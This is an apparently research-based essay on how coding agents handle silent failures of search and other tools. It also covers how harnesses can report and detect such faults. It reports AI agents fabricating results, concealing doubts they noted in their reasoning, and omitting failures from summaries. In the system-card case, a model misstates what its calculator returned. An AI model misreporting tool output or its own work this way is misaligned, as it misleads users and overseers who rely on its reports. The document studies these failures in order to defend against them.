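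This result is weaker evidence about coding agents than the paper's title suggests. All of these models are small, and two other model families of the same size agreed with the network only 53% and 60% of the time. Deferring was also often sensible, because the network classified 30% to 71% of papers correctly, depending on how closely a paper's class matched those of its neighbours, while the 7-billion-parameter model without the tool managed 16% to 42%. In one group, a simple lookup of neighbouring papers' classes was more accurate than the network, at 81% against 71%. Wang and Vemuri count this as a better option that the agent ignored, but the agent that deferred could not have used the lookup, because they gave it to a separate version of the agent.

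Two other experiments provide only weak evidence that stronger models do better. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), corrupted results lowered accuracy on maths problems from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku and to 81.5% for the stronger Claude Sonnet. The 72.4% and 81.5% figures each come from fewer than 30 runs, so the difference between the models could be due to chance. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tested data-analysis agents. Those built on a GPT model completed 92% to 99% of tasks when the tools worked, but their success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when the tools silently returned corrupted results. A high score on ordinary tasks therefore doesn't show that an agent can cope with a faulty tool.

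Model capability mattered most when the agent had a visible error to repair. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate after a "permission denied" error rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Users may not always want an agent to change permissions, since someone may have restricted the file deliberately. DeepSeek-V4 still fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial data, where no error message prompted a repair.

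### Noticing an error and passing it on

A model may accept a wrong result because it doesn't notice a problem, or it may notice one and report the result anyway. Yang and colleagues found many cases of the second kind. Agents tended to make more tool calls when results were corrupted, especially in the code tests, which suggests that something prompted them to check.

The written reasoning is more direct evidence, and the researchers could read it in full for two Qwen models. In the code runs where these models gave a corrupted number in their final answer, the reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% of the time for one model and 96% for the other. It included the correct number in 73% and 64% of these runs, respectively.

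Users saw almost none of this doubt. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated an error included a warning. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the rate falls to 1.5%.

Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers that a code tool returned, but only 1.8% when the same numbers appeared in the user's message. Part of this gap may come from other differences between the two set-ups, such as whether the model had a tool to call. Web search showed no such gap, so the result doesn't show that models are generally more likely to accept information from tools than from people.

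Noticing a false empty result is the harder step, because "No matches found" conflicts with what the agent knows only if it has already seen some sign that the function exists.

### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on how the company tested the model, describes the opposite of overtrust. In one test, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

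Anthropic traced the internal signals that led to this answer. The model had worked out 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool, and this earlier result overrode the tool's. Anthropic therefore attributes the substitution to two competing calculations rather than an intention to deceive. However, signals associated with deception appeared just after the model wrote 491, which suggests that it then recognised its report as false.

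The user got the right number but was not told that the calculator was broken. The card describes this as a pattern across Anthropic's automated tests but gives no rate. A coding agent could do the same with a broken search tool, for instance by remembering a function from a popular library and reporting that `grep` had found it.

Anthropic publishes rates for a simpler kind of invention, using 500 prompts that ask a model to run code, read a file or query a database when it has no tool for doing so. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the share of responses without invented output was 35.1% for Opus 4.5, 26.0% for Opus 4.6 and 84.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 ranks that model first on the test. It also explains that Anthropic built the test from prompts on which Opus 4.6 had failed, which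 makes Opus 4.6 look worse than it is.

The same card includes several tests that come closer to a coding agent's work:

- **Flawed data.** The model has to report a figure from a small program that handles bad data points unreasonably, for example by counting broken measurements as zero. Earlier Claude models often noticed the problem and reported the figure anyway. Opus 4.8 was the first never to report a false number.
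- **Summaries of failed work.** The model has to summarise a coding session that partly failed. Opus 4.8 left out important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview.
- **Misleading code.** The model has to trace a value through several files, one of which silently changes it. Opus 4.8 made no mistakes, while Opus 4.7 gave a wrong answer 25% of the time.

These are large improvements, and the second is particularly relevant because the prompt did not ask whether anything had gone wrong. But Anthropic calls the tests relatively simple "toy" evaluations and warns that they are much shorter than the sessions in which such failures are most likely. The card is dated 28 May 2026, and within a week Claude Code users had reported that Opus 4.8 invented tool output in long or parallel sessions. Opus 4.8 is also one of the four models that adopted about half of the plausible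 search errors.

In Anthropic's tests, the bad data point, failed test or misleading function is somewhere in the material the model sees, so a diligent model can find it. But a corrupted search result may contain no sign that anything is wrong.

### Written reasoning and instructions

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* repeated its main experiment in two modified versions. In one, the agents had to act without writing any reasoning. In the other, the prompt told them to report when data was unavailable and never to give a value they had not obtained from a tool.

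| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated after partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38% |
| No written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |

When the agents did not write out their reasoning, they solved as many tasks as before, but fabrications replaced some of the honest failures, which fell from 37.1% to 28.9% of runs. Fabrication rose for every model and every type of fault. Writing out their reasoning apparently gave the agents a chance to notice that a result looked incomplete.

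The honesty instruction helped most when the tool returned an explicit error. After a "permission denied" error, for instance, fabrication dropped from 15% to 6%. After partial data, it rose by two points, a change small enough to be chance. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* explains that an instruction not to fabricate can't help an agent that hasn't detected that its data is incomplete. An agent that adds up half the rows of a table has no sign that it is breaking the instruction, since every number it used came from a tool. Likewise, an agent that reads "No matches found" and reports that the project has no `parse_config` is repeating what its tool returned.

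Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models, telling them to compare each result with what they knew, verify conflicting results with more tool calls, or tell the user about conflicts.

| Instruction | Search errors adopted | Accuracy with correct search results | Code errors adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 90.9% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 94.2% | 30.4% |
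| Disclose | 72.0% | 93.3% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare worked best for search, but it lowered accuracy with a working tool because the models also treated correct results as suspect. The instruction to verify did not cause that drop, so it is the better default. The gains are much smaller than the 35 points GPT-3.5 gained from a disclaimer in the calculator experiment, and even with the best instruction, the agents adopted about 30% of the code errors.

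A more specific instruction might do better, such as telling the agent to routinely run a known-answer query, one whose correct result it already knows. The code tool altered every number it printed, so an agent that asked it for 2 + 2 would not have got 4. An agent that runs these checks routinely can find the fault without first suspecting the original result.

Labeling the results helped less. When the researchers marked corrupted search results as having "Low" reliability and told the models to consider the label, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. A search tool that doesn't detect its own failure couldn't supply this label anyway.

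### Can training teach a model to doubt its tools?

One obstacle is the way tests score answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a model trained on such scores learns to guess. Because guessing can raise a model's share of correct answers, Anthropic also reports a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers of six models on all four of the card's factual tests, mainly because it abstained when it was unsure. Models can therefore learn to abstain, at least on questions they answer from memory.

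Penalizing wrong answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem for search. In the earlier `parse_config` example, one empty result left a 22% chance that the function existed, so "it doesn't exist" had a 78% chance of being right. Under the net score, answering beats abstaining on average whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, so the agent should still answer. Abstaining is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.5 times the reward for a right one (0.78 / 0.22). In coding tasks, the agent may not face a penalty, because the second `parse_config` passes its tests.

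Training with a search tool that always works also doesn't reward a model for running extra checks, because each one takes time and finds nothing. A natural remedy is to break the tools during training, which Yang and colleagues tried with web search on three open models.

They compared several standard training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates successful runs, and one version included runs in which a model resisted a corrupted result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the model two responses to the same corrupted result and trains it to prefer the one that resisted it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones, whether the search result was correct or corrupted. The table shows the share of search errors that each model adopted.

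| Model | Before training | Imitation, with resisting runs | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 83.1% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.8% | 78.6% | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 71.6% | 66.1% | 68.1% |

Only DPO helped all three models, by one to five points. Imitation made two of them worse and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy when results were correct from 94.5% to 85.6%. The researchers tried a fourth method on a smaller Gemma model, and it raised adoption in all three versions they trained.

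The training and test questions came from different datasets, but both used web search with wrong answers inserted into the results. So the models improved little even on the kind of fault they had trained on, which gives no reason to expect better results on a new one, such as an index that silently returns nothing. Larger training runs might still work, since these were small compared with the training a laboratory does before releasing a model.

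The models fail even though their internal activations contain information that distinguishes corrupted results from correct ones. In the code tests, a simple classifier that read the activations of three models could tell the two apart almost perfectly, though this may have been easier because half of the errors reversed the sign of the number. Yang and colleagues then pushed the activations towards the "corrupted" state while the model was writing. This generally reduced adoption, but accuracy improved clearly only for Qwen3-30B, and the strongest push made all three models less accurate even when the results were correct.

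### How far can the model alone be relied on?

The favourable results mostly concern faults that show visible signs. When a tool is missing, returns an error or works on visibly bad data, recent models often report the problem, and instructing them to be honest makes this more likely. Where possible, it is worth using a newer model and letting it reason before it acts.

Even a perfect reasoner cannot tell a false empty result from a true one by looking at the result alone. An agent that searches once, gets nothing and writes its own `parse_config` will therefore sometimes create a duplicate. A more capable model can reduce this risk only by gathering more evidence, for instance by running a second search and a query whose answer it already knows.

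Models can run these checks themselves, but the experiments give little reason to expect them to do so unprompted. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents seldom repeated a call that had returned partial or malformed data, even though they could inspect that data. An empty result leaves the model nothing to inspect, so the model depends on the search tool to report what it covered and whether it finished.

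## What should a search tool say when it finds nothing?

A search tool should report whether it finished and which files it covered. "No matches found" omits both, although the harness usually has this information or can easily get it. For example, a harness that runs ripgrep has the starting directory and the exit status, and can get the number of files searched with the `--stats` option.

### Four outcomes

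A result format for search needs at least four statuses.

| Status | When the tool uses it | Example | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | The search finished, and the result lists every match | "3 matches in 412 files" | The pattern occurs in these places |
| No matches | The search finished and found nothing | "0 matches in 412 files under /work/app" | The pattern does not occur in those files |
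| Incomplete | The search stopped early, could not read some files or cut its list short | "0 matches in the 180 files searched before the time limit" | Any matches are real, but there may be others |
| Failed | No usable search took place | "0 files searched: the path does not exist" | Nothing about the project |

A search counts as finished if it covered its stated scope. Ripgrep can skip git-ignored files and still finish, but the result should include that exclusion. Otherwise, an agent that sees that 412 files were searched may assume they are the whole project.

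Incomplete searches need their own status. If the tool reports them as successful, the agent can mistake part of the data for all of it. This kind of fault led to the most fabrication in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. If the tool reports them as failed, the harness may discard valid matches, as OpenCode's file-name search did because of one broken link.

### Fields that show coverage

| Field | Problem it can reveal |
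|---|---|
| Resolved path | The search ran in the wrong directory or in an old copy of the project |
| Files searched and skipped | The function is in a file that the tool considers too large or binary |
| Ignore rules applied | A rule meant for personal settings also hides `src/settings` |
| Errors | The tool could not open a folder, or the search program crashed |
| Truncation | The list shows 100 of 140 matching files |
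| Age of the index | The index describes a commit from before someone added the function |

A search tool should list the ignore rules it applied, because it may add its own. JuroOravec reported on Cursor's forum that the agent's Grep tool returned fewer results than ripgrep did on the same project. JuroOravec could only guess that extra exclusions or nested repositories were the cause, because the tool doesn't list its rules.

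When a search tool may truncate its results, the most useful field it can return is the total number of matches. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) considers a lookup that returns only the first matching record. The agent sees one record whether one or several match. It can't determine which from a note about the limit, but it can from a total or a full list.

### The `parse_config` result, before and after

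Take the earlier case in which the harness starts ripgrep in `src/cli` and the agent asks for `src/settings`. A wrapper that discards the resulting error returns this:

```
No matches found
```

With the fields above, the same search returns this:

```
status: failed
0 files were searched because the path did not resolve.
requested path: src/settings
resolved path: /work/app/src/cli/src/settings (does not exist)
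This result does not show whether parse_config exists.
Next step: call grep with path "/work/app/src/settings".
```

The resolved path shows what went wrong, since it should not include `src/cli`. The harness should check that the new path exists before suggesting it.

A finished search can also point to a missing file. If a rule in `.gitignore` hides the settings folder, the result could be:

```
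status: no_matches
0 matches for parse_config in 37 files under /work/app/src
skipped: src/settings/ (rule "settings/" in /work/app/.gitignore)
```

Here the tool worked as designed, and the agent can learn from the third line where to look next. Ripgrep lists the paths it skipped and the rules that excluded them when run with `--debug`, so a wrapper can build this line without working out the rules itself.

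### Does clearer wording change what agents claim?

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) is the closest test of this idea. It used search results from a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 historical documents. One tool searched only the first million characters of each text field. Its output mentioned this limit when it found a match, but after a miss the output included the words "Searched the FULL text". Seven documents contained terms that first appeared beyond the limit, so searches for those terms gave false empty results. Another tool's output began "Found 20 document(s)" for the year 1920, although the archive had 4,772 for that year.

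Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the same results in two wordings, one misleading and one clear. The table shows how many of their answers claimed more than the evidence supported. Each figure is based on 120 answers.

| What the misleading wording hid | Misleading wording | Clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool searched | 100% | 8% |
| How many matches existed | 62% | 0% |
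| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% |

In the first row, which is the most relevant to code search, the clear wording almost eliminated the error. But the clear versions also included instructions on how to treat the result, so the experiment doesn't show how much the facts alone would have helped. In the last row, users wanted an ID that the output did not contain, and agents usually gave them the wrong kind of ID, even when that ID was labeled.

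Having a second model check the answers does not make up for a misleading result. For the first three problems, Jeffries had three models judge 30 false answers against the tool output. They accepted every answer when they saw the misleading wording and rejected every one when they saw the clear wording.

### Suggesting a next step

The failed search in the example ends with a suggested tool call. Xu and Wu (2026) found in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* that such advice can do harm if the agent can't follow it. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Xu and Wu made tool calls fail in simulated tasks and varied the error message. The five OpenAI models they tested could call tools but had no terminal.

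| Failure | Advice after the cause | Tasks recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Expired login | None | 82% |
| Expired login | Run a terminal command | 45% |
| Expired login | Call the login tool | 84% |
| Rate limit | "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| Rate limit | Wait a few seconds and call the named tool again | 88% |

The agents had the login tool in every case, but most stopped when the message told them to run a command. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%. By the same reasoning, a search tool with an outdated index should suggest a direct file search if the agent has a tool for that. It shouldn't tell the agent to run "Cursor: Resync Index", which is a command for the user.

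When the agent made a mistake in its own call, such as leaving out an argument, the message's wording changed recovery by at most four points. Detailed messages are therefore most useful for problems the agent can't see, such as a wrong working directory.

### When a search tool refuses to return results

A search engine that ranks passages rarely returns an empty list, even when none of them are relevant. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tests what happens if the tool instead withholds passages it classifies as unreliable.

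Their index held 21 million passages from Wikipedia. They chose 557 questions and ran each one twice, first with the full index and then after making the question unanswerable by deleting the articles that answered it and any other passage containing the answer. In the main tests, the tool refused every search in the second run and none in the first. The tool's description did not mention refusals.

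The table shows how often six of the seven agents abstained on unanswerable questions, averaged over the two question sets. It omits Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took fewer of the tests.

| Agent | Ordinary results | Ordinary results, with an instruction in the system prompt | Refusal with an explanation | Refusal with an explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
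| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | Over 99% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not tested | 1% | 5% |

The explained refusal raised abstention from 23% to 97% for the two Qwen models combined. Wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5% across these two models and Haiku.

After refusals, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory, getting 39% of the unanswerable questions right and about 43% wrong. Memory helps more with Wikipedia facts than with a private codebase, so they might behave differently in code search. An instruction in the system prompt worked better for them than any refusal. Search-R1, trained with a reward for exact answers, searched more often after a refusal but still answered. In 72% of its wrong answers after refusals, its reasoning described a finding it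 had never received.

**Wording** made a large difference to the agents that responded to refusals. These are the averages for the two Qwen models and Haiku:

| What the tool returned | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 24.4% |
| Passages with a warning of low confidence | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| The code `NULL_RESULT` alone | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
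| The same, with advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

The explanation was that the tool had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information. The Qwen models already abstained in most cases when given an empty list, and the explanation improved on that only slightly. The advice made the most difference for Haiku. The warning had little effect while the irrelevant passages were still visible.

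The high figure for an empty list is only partly reassuring for code search. The agents in this experiment were right to rely on the empty list because the index lacked the answer, but an agent that responds this readily to an empty result has no protection against a false one.

**Imperfect triggers** limit the benefit in practice. A real search engine has no list of the questions its index can answer, so it needs a detector to trigger refusals. The table compares four detectors using Qwen3-8B, again averaged over both sets of questions.

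| Detector | Unanswerable questions with a refusal | Answerable questions with a refusal | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the search scores | 27% | 6% | 26% |
| A model that scores relevance, strict setting | 33% | 5% | 31% |
| The same model, looser setting | 54% | 10% | 45% |
| A language model as judge | 66% | 31% | 55% |
| Perfect detector | 100% | 0% | 94% |

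The best detector missed a third of the unanswerable questions and wrongly refused searches for almost a third of the answerable ones. An embedding index of code faces the same trade-off between missed and wrongful refusals. A plain text search has an advantage because it can report facts, such as a timeout or a count of zero files, instead of predicting whether its results are relevant.

### What current tools report

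Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines two kinds of error. A protocol error means that the request itself was faulty, for example because it named an unknown tool. A tool execution error is a normal reply with `isError` set to true, and the harness should pass it to the model. Invalid arguments now count as tool execution errors, so that the model can correct them.

This flag separates a failed search from a finished one, but it can't mark a search as incomplete. Ordinary replies set another field, `resultType`, to "complete", which means that the call needs no further input, not that the tool searched everything. The specification's own example of a failed call has the same value.

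A search tool can fill this gap by declaring its own fields, such as `status` and `files_searched`, in an output schema. The specification requires the server's structured results to follow that schema. The tool should also state the important facts in the result's text. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers, says the text is all the model has to work with after an error. In its example, a request for a missing note returns an error that lists the existing notes.

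Coding harnesses vary in what they show the model when a search returns nothing. SWE-agent, a coding agent from 2024, reported that the command had run successfully and produced no output. The model could tell from this message that the missing output was not a display fault, but not whether the command had searched the right files.

The research harness built by Fan and colleagues is inconsistent in how it reports its limits. Its `grep_text` tool skips files over 10 MB without mentioning them in the result, while `read_file` returns an error for a file above its size limit and suggests a shell command instead. Its shell tool comes closest to reporting an "incomplete" status, because when a command times out, it returns the output so far and sets `timed_out` to true.

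CodeNib, a system that prepares several indexes of a project for coding agents, records the commit and status of each index in a manifest (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, *CodeNib*, 2026). If a required index is missing, CodeNib stops during setup, before the agent starts work. If an optional index fails to build, CodeNib records the failure in the manifest and withholds the tools that can't work without it, while the other indexes stay usable. Cursor's index, by contrast, returned a valid empty result when it was not ready.

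Even a manifest can be wrong if someone edited the files while CodeNib was building the index. Yu and colleagues also tested one method of updating the code graph on 24 changes. Every update finished without an error, but only 13 produced the same graph as a full rebuild. A recent date on an index therefore doesn't show that the update worked.

### The cost of saying more

A search tool should report its status in the result itself rather than in a separate log, because agents can be less accurate when they have to open a file to see search output. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 116 questions about long conversation histories. GPT-5.4 in Codex answered 93.1% correctly when `grep` results appeared directly in its context, but 55.2% when the harness saved them to a file that the model had to open. Saving the results to a file lowered accuracy in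 nine of ten combinations of model and harness and left it unchanged in the other.

The study also reports large differences between harnesses. With `grep`, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in the researchers' own harness and 76.7% in Claude Code. This comparison is less dependable because Opus in Claude Code scored 94.0% in the second experiment, also with `grep` and the full histories. The questions were about conversations, not code, and Sen and colleagues caution that exact text search may suit such questions unusually well.

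Longer results take up more context, normally for the rest of the task. LocAgent, an agent that finds the code relevant to a problem, finished 78 of 90 runs instead of 65 when Yu and colleagues connected it to CodeNib. They attribute this to CodeNib's shorter answers. Listing every skipped file would make results longer, especially in a project with thousands of ignored dependencies.

Another problem with frequent warnings is that if every result warns that ignored files may contain more matches, the model may be unable to tell when the warning matters. None of these experiments measured that effect, but it is easy to limit. A finished search needs only one line with the path, the number of files searched and any skipped folder that contains source code. The tool can save longer explanations for incomplete and failed searches.

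## How can a harness detect that a search tool has failed?

A status and a file count help only if they are accurate. Cursor's index returned a well-formed empty result for files that existed, so a harness that relied on the index's own report would have passed on "no matches". To catch such faults, the harness has to test the search tool, which it can do before release, at the start of a session, on each call and across many calls.

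### Before release: break the search on purpose

Fault injection often tests the agent. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a workbench that intercepts tool calls and changes the responses before the agent receives them. Depending on the fault, its five agent configurations passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of ten tests when the fault was in running a tool, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it was in the data. A test suite that injects only error messages would make these agents look much more robust than they are.

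To test the harness, a developer should inject the fault into the search program itself, so that the wrapper has to interpret it. For example, the developer can replace ripgrep with a script that imitates a fault, then check which status the model receives.

| What the fake ripgrep does | Status the model should receive |
|---|---|
| Prints an error message and exits with status 2 | Failed |
| Prints two matches and exits with status 2 | Incomplete |
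| Prints one match and runs past the time limit | Incomplete |
| Crashes before printing anything | Failed |
| Prints a match with a Windows path and exits with status 0 | Matches |
| Prints nothing and exits with status 1 for every query | Failed, after further checks |

A second set of tests should run the real search program on every supported platform and check that it finds a known string in a test project. The tests should cover the kinds of path that, according to users' bug reports, have each caused missing results or timeouts in a released agent: the absolute path of a file, a path with a Windows drive letter, a nested repository, a project below another `.git` folder, a worktree, and a workspace with several top-level folders.

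*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes 30 design decisions for harnesses and a test for each. One test runs tools with empty or very large output and checks the text that reaches the model. Joshi's rule is that no result should reach the model empty, so the harness substitutes a sentence such as "(completed with no output)". For a search tool, the harness should make this substitution only after checking the exit status, or a failed search will look like a completed one. The tests also revealed faults in Joshi's own harness. In one mode, it reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command kept running and finished its work.

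A fault-injection test is valid only if the fault occurs. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two of the four fault types occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials, although the researchers had attached them to tools that the task required. They excluded every trial without its fault, which left 1,694 of 1,920. Similarly, replacing a search result with an empty one changes nothing if the function being searched for doesn't exist. To guard against this, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, compared each faulty run with a normal run of the same task to confirm that the fault had left the expected trace.

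A correct final answer doesn't show that the harness detected the fault. As *SSCBench* (2026) explains, later tool calls may turn up the correct information in one run but not in another. For example, an agent might open `loader.py` for some other reason and find `parse_config` there, even though the search was broken. The test should therefore check both the agent's answer and the status that the harness assigned to the search.

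The checks can also fail silently. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied 22 silent incidents in a personal assistant that had run continuously since March 2026. Because of a mismatched field name, 67 of its automated checks had run empty code for months and passed every time. Wu found them after deliberately causing a problem that a new check should have caught and seeing that no alarm went off. The project now tests every new check this way.

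Even working tests are mostly useful for stopping old faults from returning. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, while checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 from recurring.

### At the start of a session: a known-answer query

Users have machines and projects that the developer never tested, so the harness should test the search tool again when a session starts. It can first run `rg --version`, which catches a missing binary or one that the system can't run. Passing this check does not show that searches work, because ripgrep ran normally even when Cursor 3.6.21's search tools returned nothing.

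A known-answer query tests the search itself:

1. The harness reads a source file directly, without using the search tool.
2. It picks a distinctive line, such as `def parse_config(path):`.
3. It searches for that line as plain text, using the same tool and filters as the model.
4. It checks that the result includes the file.

The query should name the folder rather than the file, so that it also tests the ignore rules. A useful second test is to search for a long random string, which should find nothing. Any match suggests that the tool is ignoring the pattern or returning an old result.

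The choice of file determines which faults the query can catch. For example, the query would have caught Cursor's nested-repository fault only if the line came from the inner repository. The harness can search for one line from each top-level folder at the start. When a later search comes back empty, it can search for another line from the folder the agent just searched. To check whether an index is up to date, it can search for a line the agent recently wrote.

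### On each call: compare the signals

Each local search gives the harness an exit status, error output and a list of matches, and ripgrep can also report how many files it searched. Checking these costs almost nothing. Some faults become visible only when two of the signals conflict:

- **Status 0 but no matches in the result.** The search program found something and the wrapper lost it. This check would have caught Crush's fault with Windows paths.
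- **Status 1 and no files searched.** The program finished normally without reading any of the project.
- **A sudden drop in the number of files.** If one search of a folder covers 412 files and the next covers 37, the working directory or the ignore rules may have changed.

The harness should also keep error output separate from results. The longest incident Wu studied was a backup that failed for 60 days. The operators investigated it with programs that list open files and permissions, but macOS was blocking these programs too, so they returned no output, and the logs recorded this as normal. The operators now capture error messages separately and label blocked calls as "sandbox_denied". A coding agent that searches inside a sandbox also needs to distinguish blocked searches from those that found nothing.

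### Across calls: too many empty results

In the earlier `parse_config` calculation, a fault became the more likely explanation after three searches in a row for different functions returned nothing. The harness can count consecutive empty results like these and repeat the known-answer query after the third.

A harness can also keep a list of search patterns that returned nothing and check for them in each file the agent later reads. Suppose a search of the whole project for `parse_config` returns nothing, and the agent then opens a file that contains the name. If nobody has edited the file since the search, either the empty result was false or the search deliberately skipped that file.

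A developer can monitor the share of searches that return nothing across many users, but the overall figure may hide a serious fault. Suppose that 20% of searches normally come back empty and that a tenth of all searches run on Windows. If a new version breaks a fifth of the Windows searches, the overall share of empty results rises to at most 22%.

| Group | Empty results before | Empty results after |
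|---|---|---|
| All searches | 20% | 21.6% |
| Searches on Windows | 20% | 36% |
| Searches affected by the fault | 20% | 100% |

The overall rise in empty results from 20% to 21.6% could easily be mistaken for a change in what users are working on. The rise is much clearer on Windows, where the developer would expect about 100 empty results in 500 searches, give or take 9, but would see about 180. The logs should therefore record the tool, its version, the platform and the project layout.

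The rate of empty searches can rise without a fault, since a new model may guess more function names. It can also stay steady despite a fault, if the fault has been present since the first release and is therefore part of the normal rate. Repeating a small random sample of the empty searches with a different tool would address both problems.

Automated monitoring may still miss many failures. In Wu's study, people discovered about 70% of the silent failures by reading the assistant's output, while more than 4,000 unit tests kept passing. The figure partly reflects how Wu chose the incidents, because a fault caught by a test never became an incident. It is still a good reason to log each time a user tells the agent that code it couldn't find does exist.

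### Comparing two search tools

When a search returns nothing, the harness can run it again with a second tool and compare the results. This can only reveal faults in parts that the two tools don't share.

| Comparison | Shared parts | Faults the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Two wrappers around one copy of ripgrep | Ripgrep, its filters and the files | Errors in one wrapper |
| An index and ripgrep in the shell | The files, and perhaps the ignore rules | A missing or outdated index |
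| Ripgrep and `git grep` | The working copy | Ripgrep bugs, and ignore rules that hide tracked files |
| Ripgrep and GNU `grep -r` | The files on disk | Ripgrep bugs and all its default filters |

Two search tools that wrap the same binary are not independent checks on each other. If the built-in Grep tool and the shell both run ripgrep 14.1.1, they apply the same ignore rules and lack the same bug fixes from later versions. Agreement between them shows only that the wrappers probably work. The harness should also record which program actually ran, because in one Cursor user's shell the command `rg` started BSD grep.

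The two programs can disagree even when neither has failed, because GNU `grep -r` reads dependencies and build output that ripgrep skips on purpose. If the extra match is in a folder of installed packages, the first result may be correct, but a match in `src/settings` needs attention. The programs also use different regex syntax, so searching for plain text gives the fairest comparison.

### Consistency checks for remote services

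With a remote service, the harness often has no second tool to compare against, but it can send several related queries and check whether the answers are consistent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* presents SilentGuard, a harness with three such checks.

**The count identity** splits a set of records in two. Let *F* be a search with conditions *C*<sub>1</sub> to *C*<sub>*k*</sub>, let *F*<sub><*k*</sub> be the same search without the last condition, and let *N* be the count that the service returns. On a working service:

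*N*(*F*) + *N*(*F*<sub><*k*</sub> and not *C*<sub>*k*</sub>) = *N*(*F*<sub><*k*</sub>)

Suppose a catalogue has 50 samples that passed quality control, and 20 of them are tumour samples. When the agent asks how many tumour samples passed, the harness sends two more queries, one for non-tumour samples that passed and one for all samples that passed.

| Service | Passed, tumour | Passed, not tumour | Sum | All passed | Identity |
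|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50 | Holds |
| Ignores the last filter | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | Broken |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Broken |
| Ignores "not" | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50 | Broken, though 20 is correct |
| Also counts 4 "tumour-adjacent" samples as tumours | 24 | 26 | 50 | 50 | Holds, though 24 is wrong |

The last two rows show how the check can raise a false alarm or miss an error. It can also miss an ignored filter if it tests only the last condition, so SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition. In a trial without a language model, testing every condition flagged 97.2% of faulty results, compared with 88.0% for testing only the last, and raised no false alarms when the service worked. It needed an average of 5.2 extra queries per search. Testing the conditions in random order and stopping at the first failure caught as many faults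 and needed 2.3 extra queries on a faulty result.

These figures cover the types of fault the researchers designed the check to catch. They later wrote six new types, which produced 132 wrong counts, and the check flagged 79 of them. It also flagged 43 correct counts, although the service was faulty in those cases too.

The identity holds only if every record clearly meets or fails each condition. A sample with no recorded type may appear in neither half, and the counts can also fail to add up if the database changes between queries. More importantly, the check tests the service, not the agent's choice of query. When the researchers replayed 60 wrong answers from real APIs, the identity would have caught only 8. In 14 cases, the agent's query had only one condition. In the other 38, the agent had asked a different question from the user's, and the service had answered it consistently.

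**The value-swap check** changes a filter's value and compares the counts. If `organism=human` and `organism=mouse` both return 37,885 genes, the service is probably ignoring the filter. This check caught 26 of the 28 misnamed filters that real APIs had ignored. It can miss an ignored filter if the total changes between the two queries, which let four wrong answers through in one experiment.

**The parameter check** compares a request with the API's published list of parameters before sending it. It needs no extra queries, and it rejects a filter such as `organism` if the API doesn't list that name. In tests on nine real APIs, agents received documentation with one wrong filter name. They reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs without a check and in 21.0% with the parameter check alone. Correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8% because the agents could correct the request.

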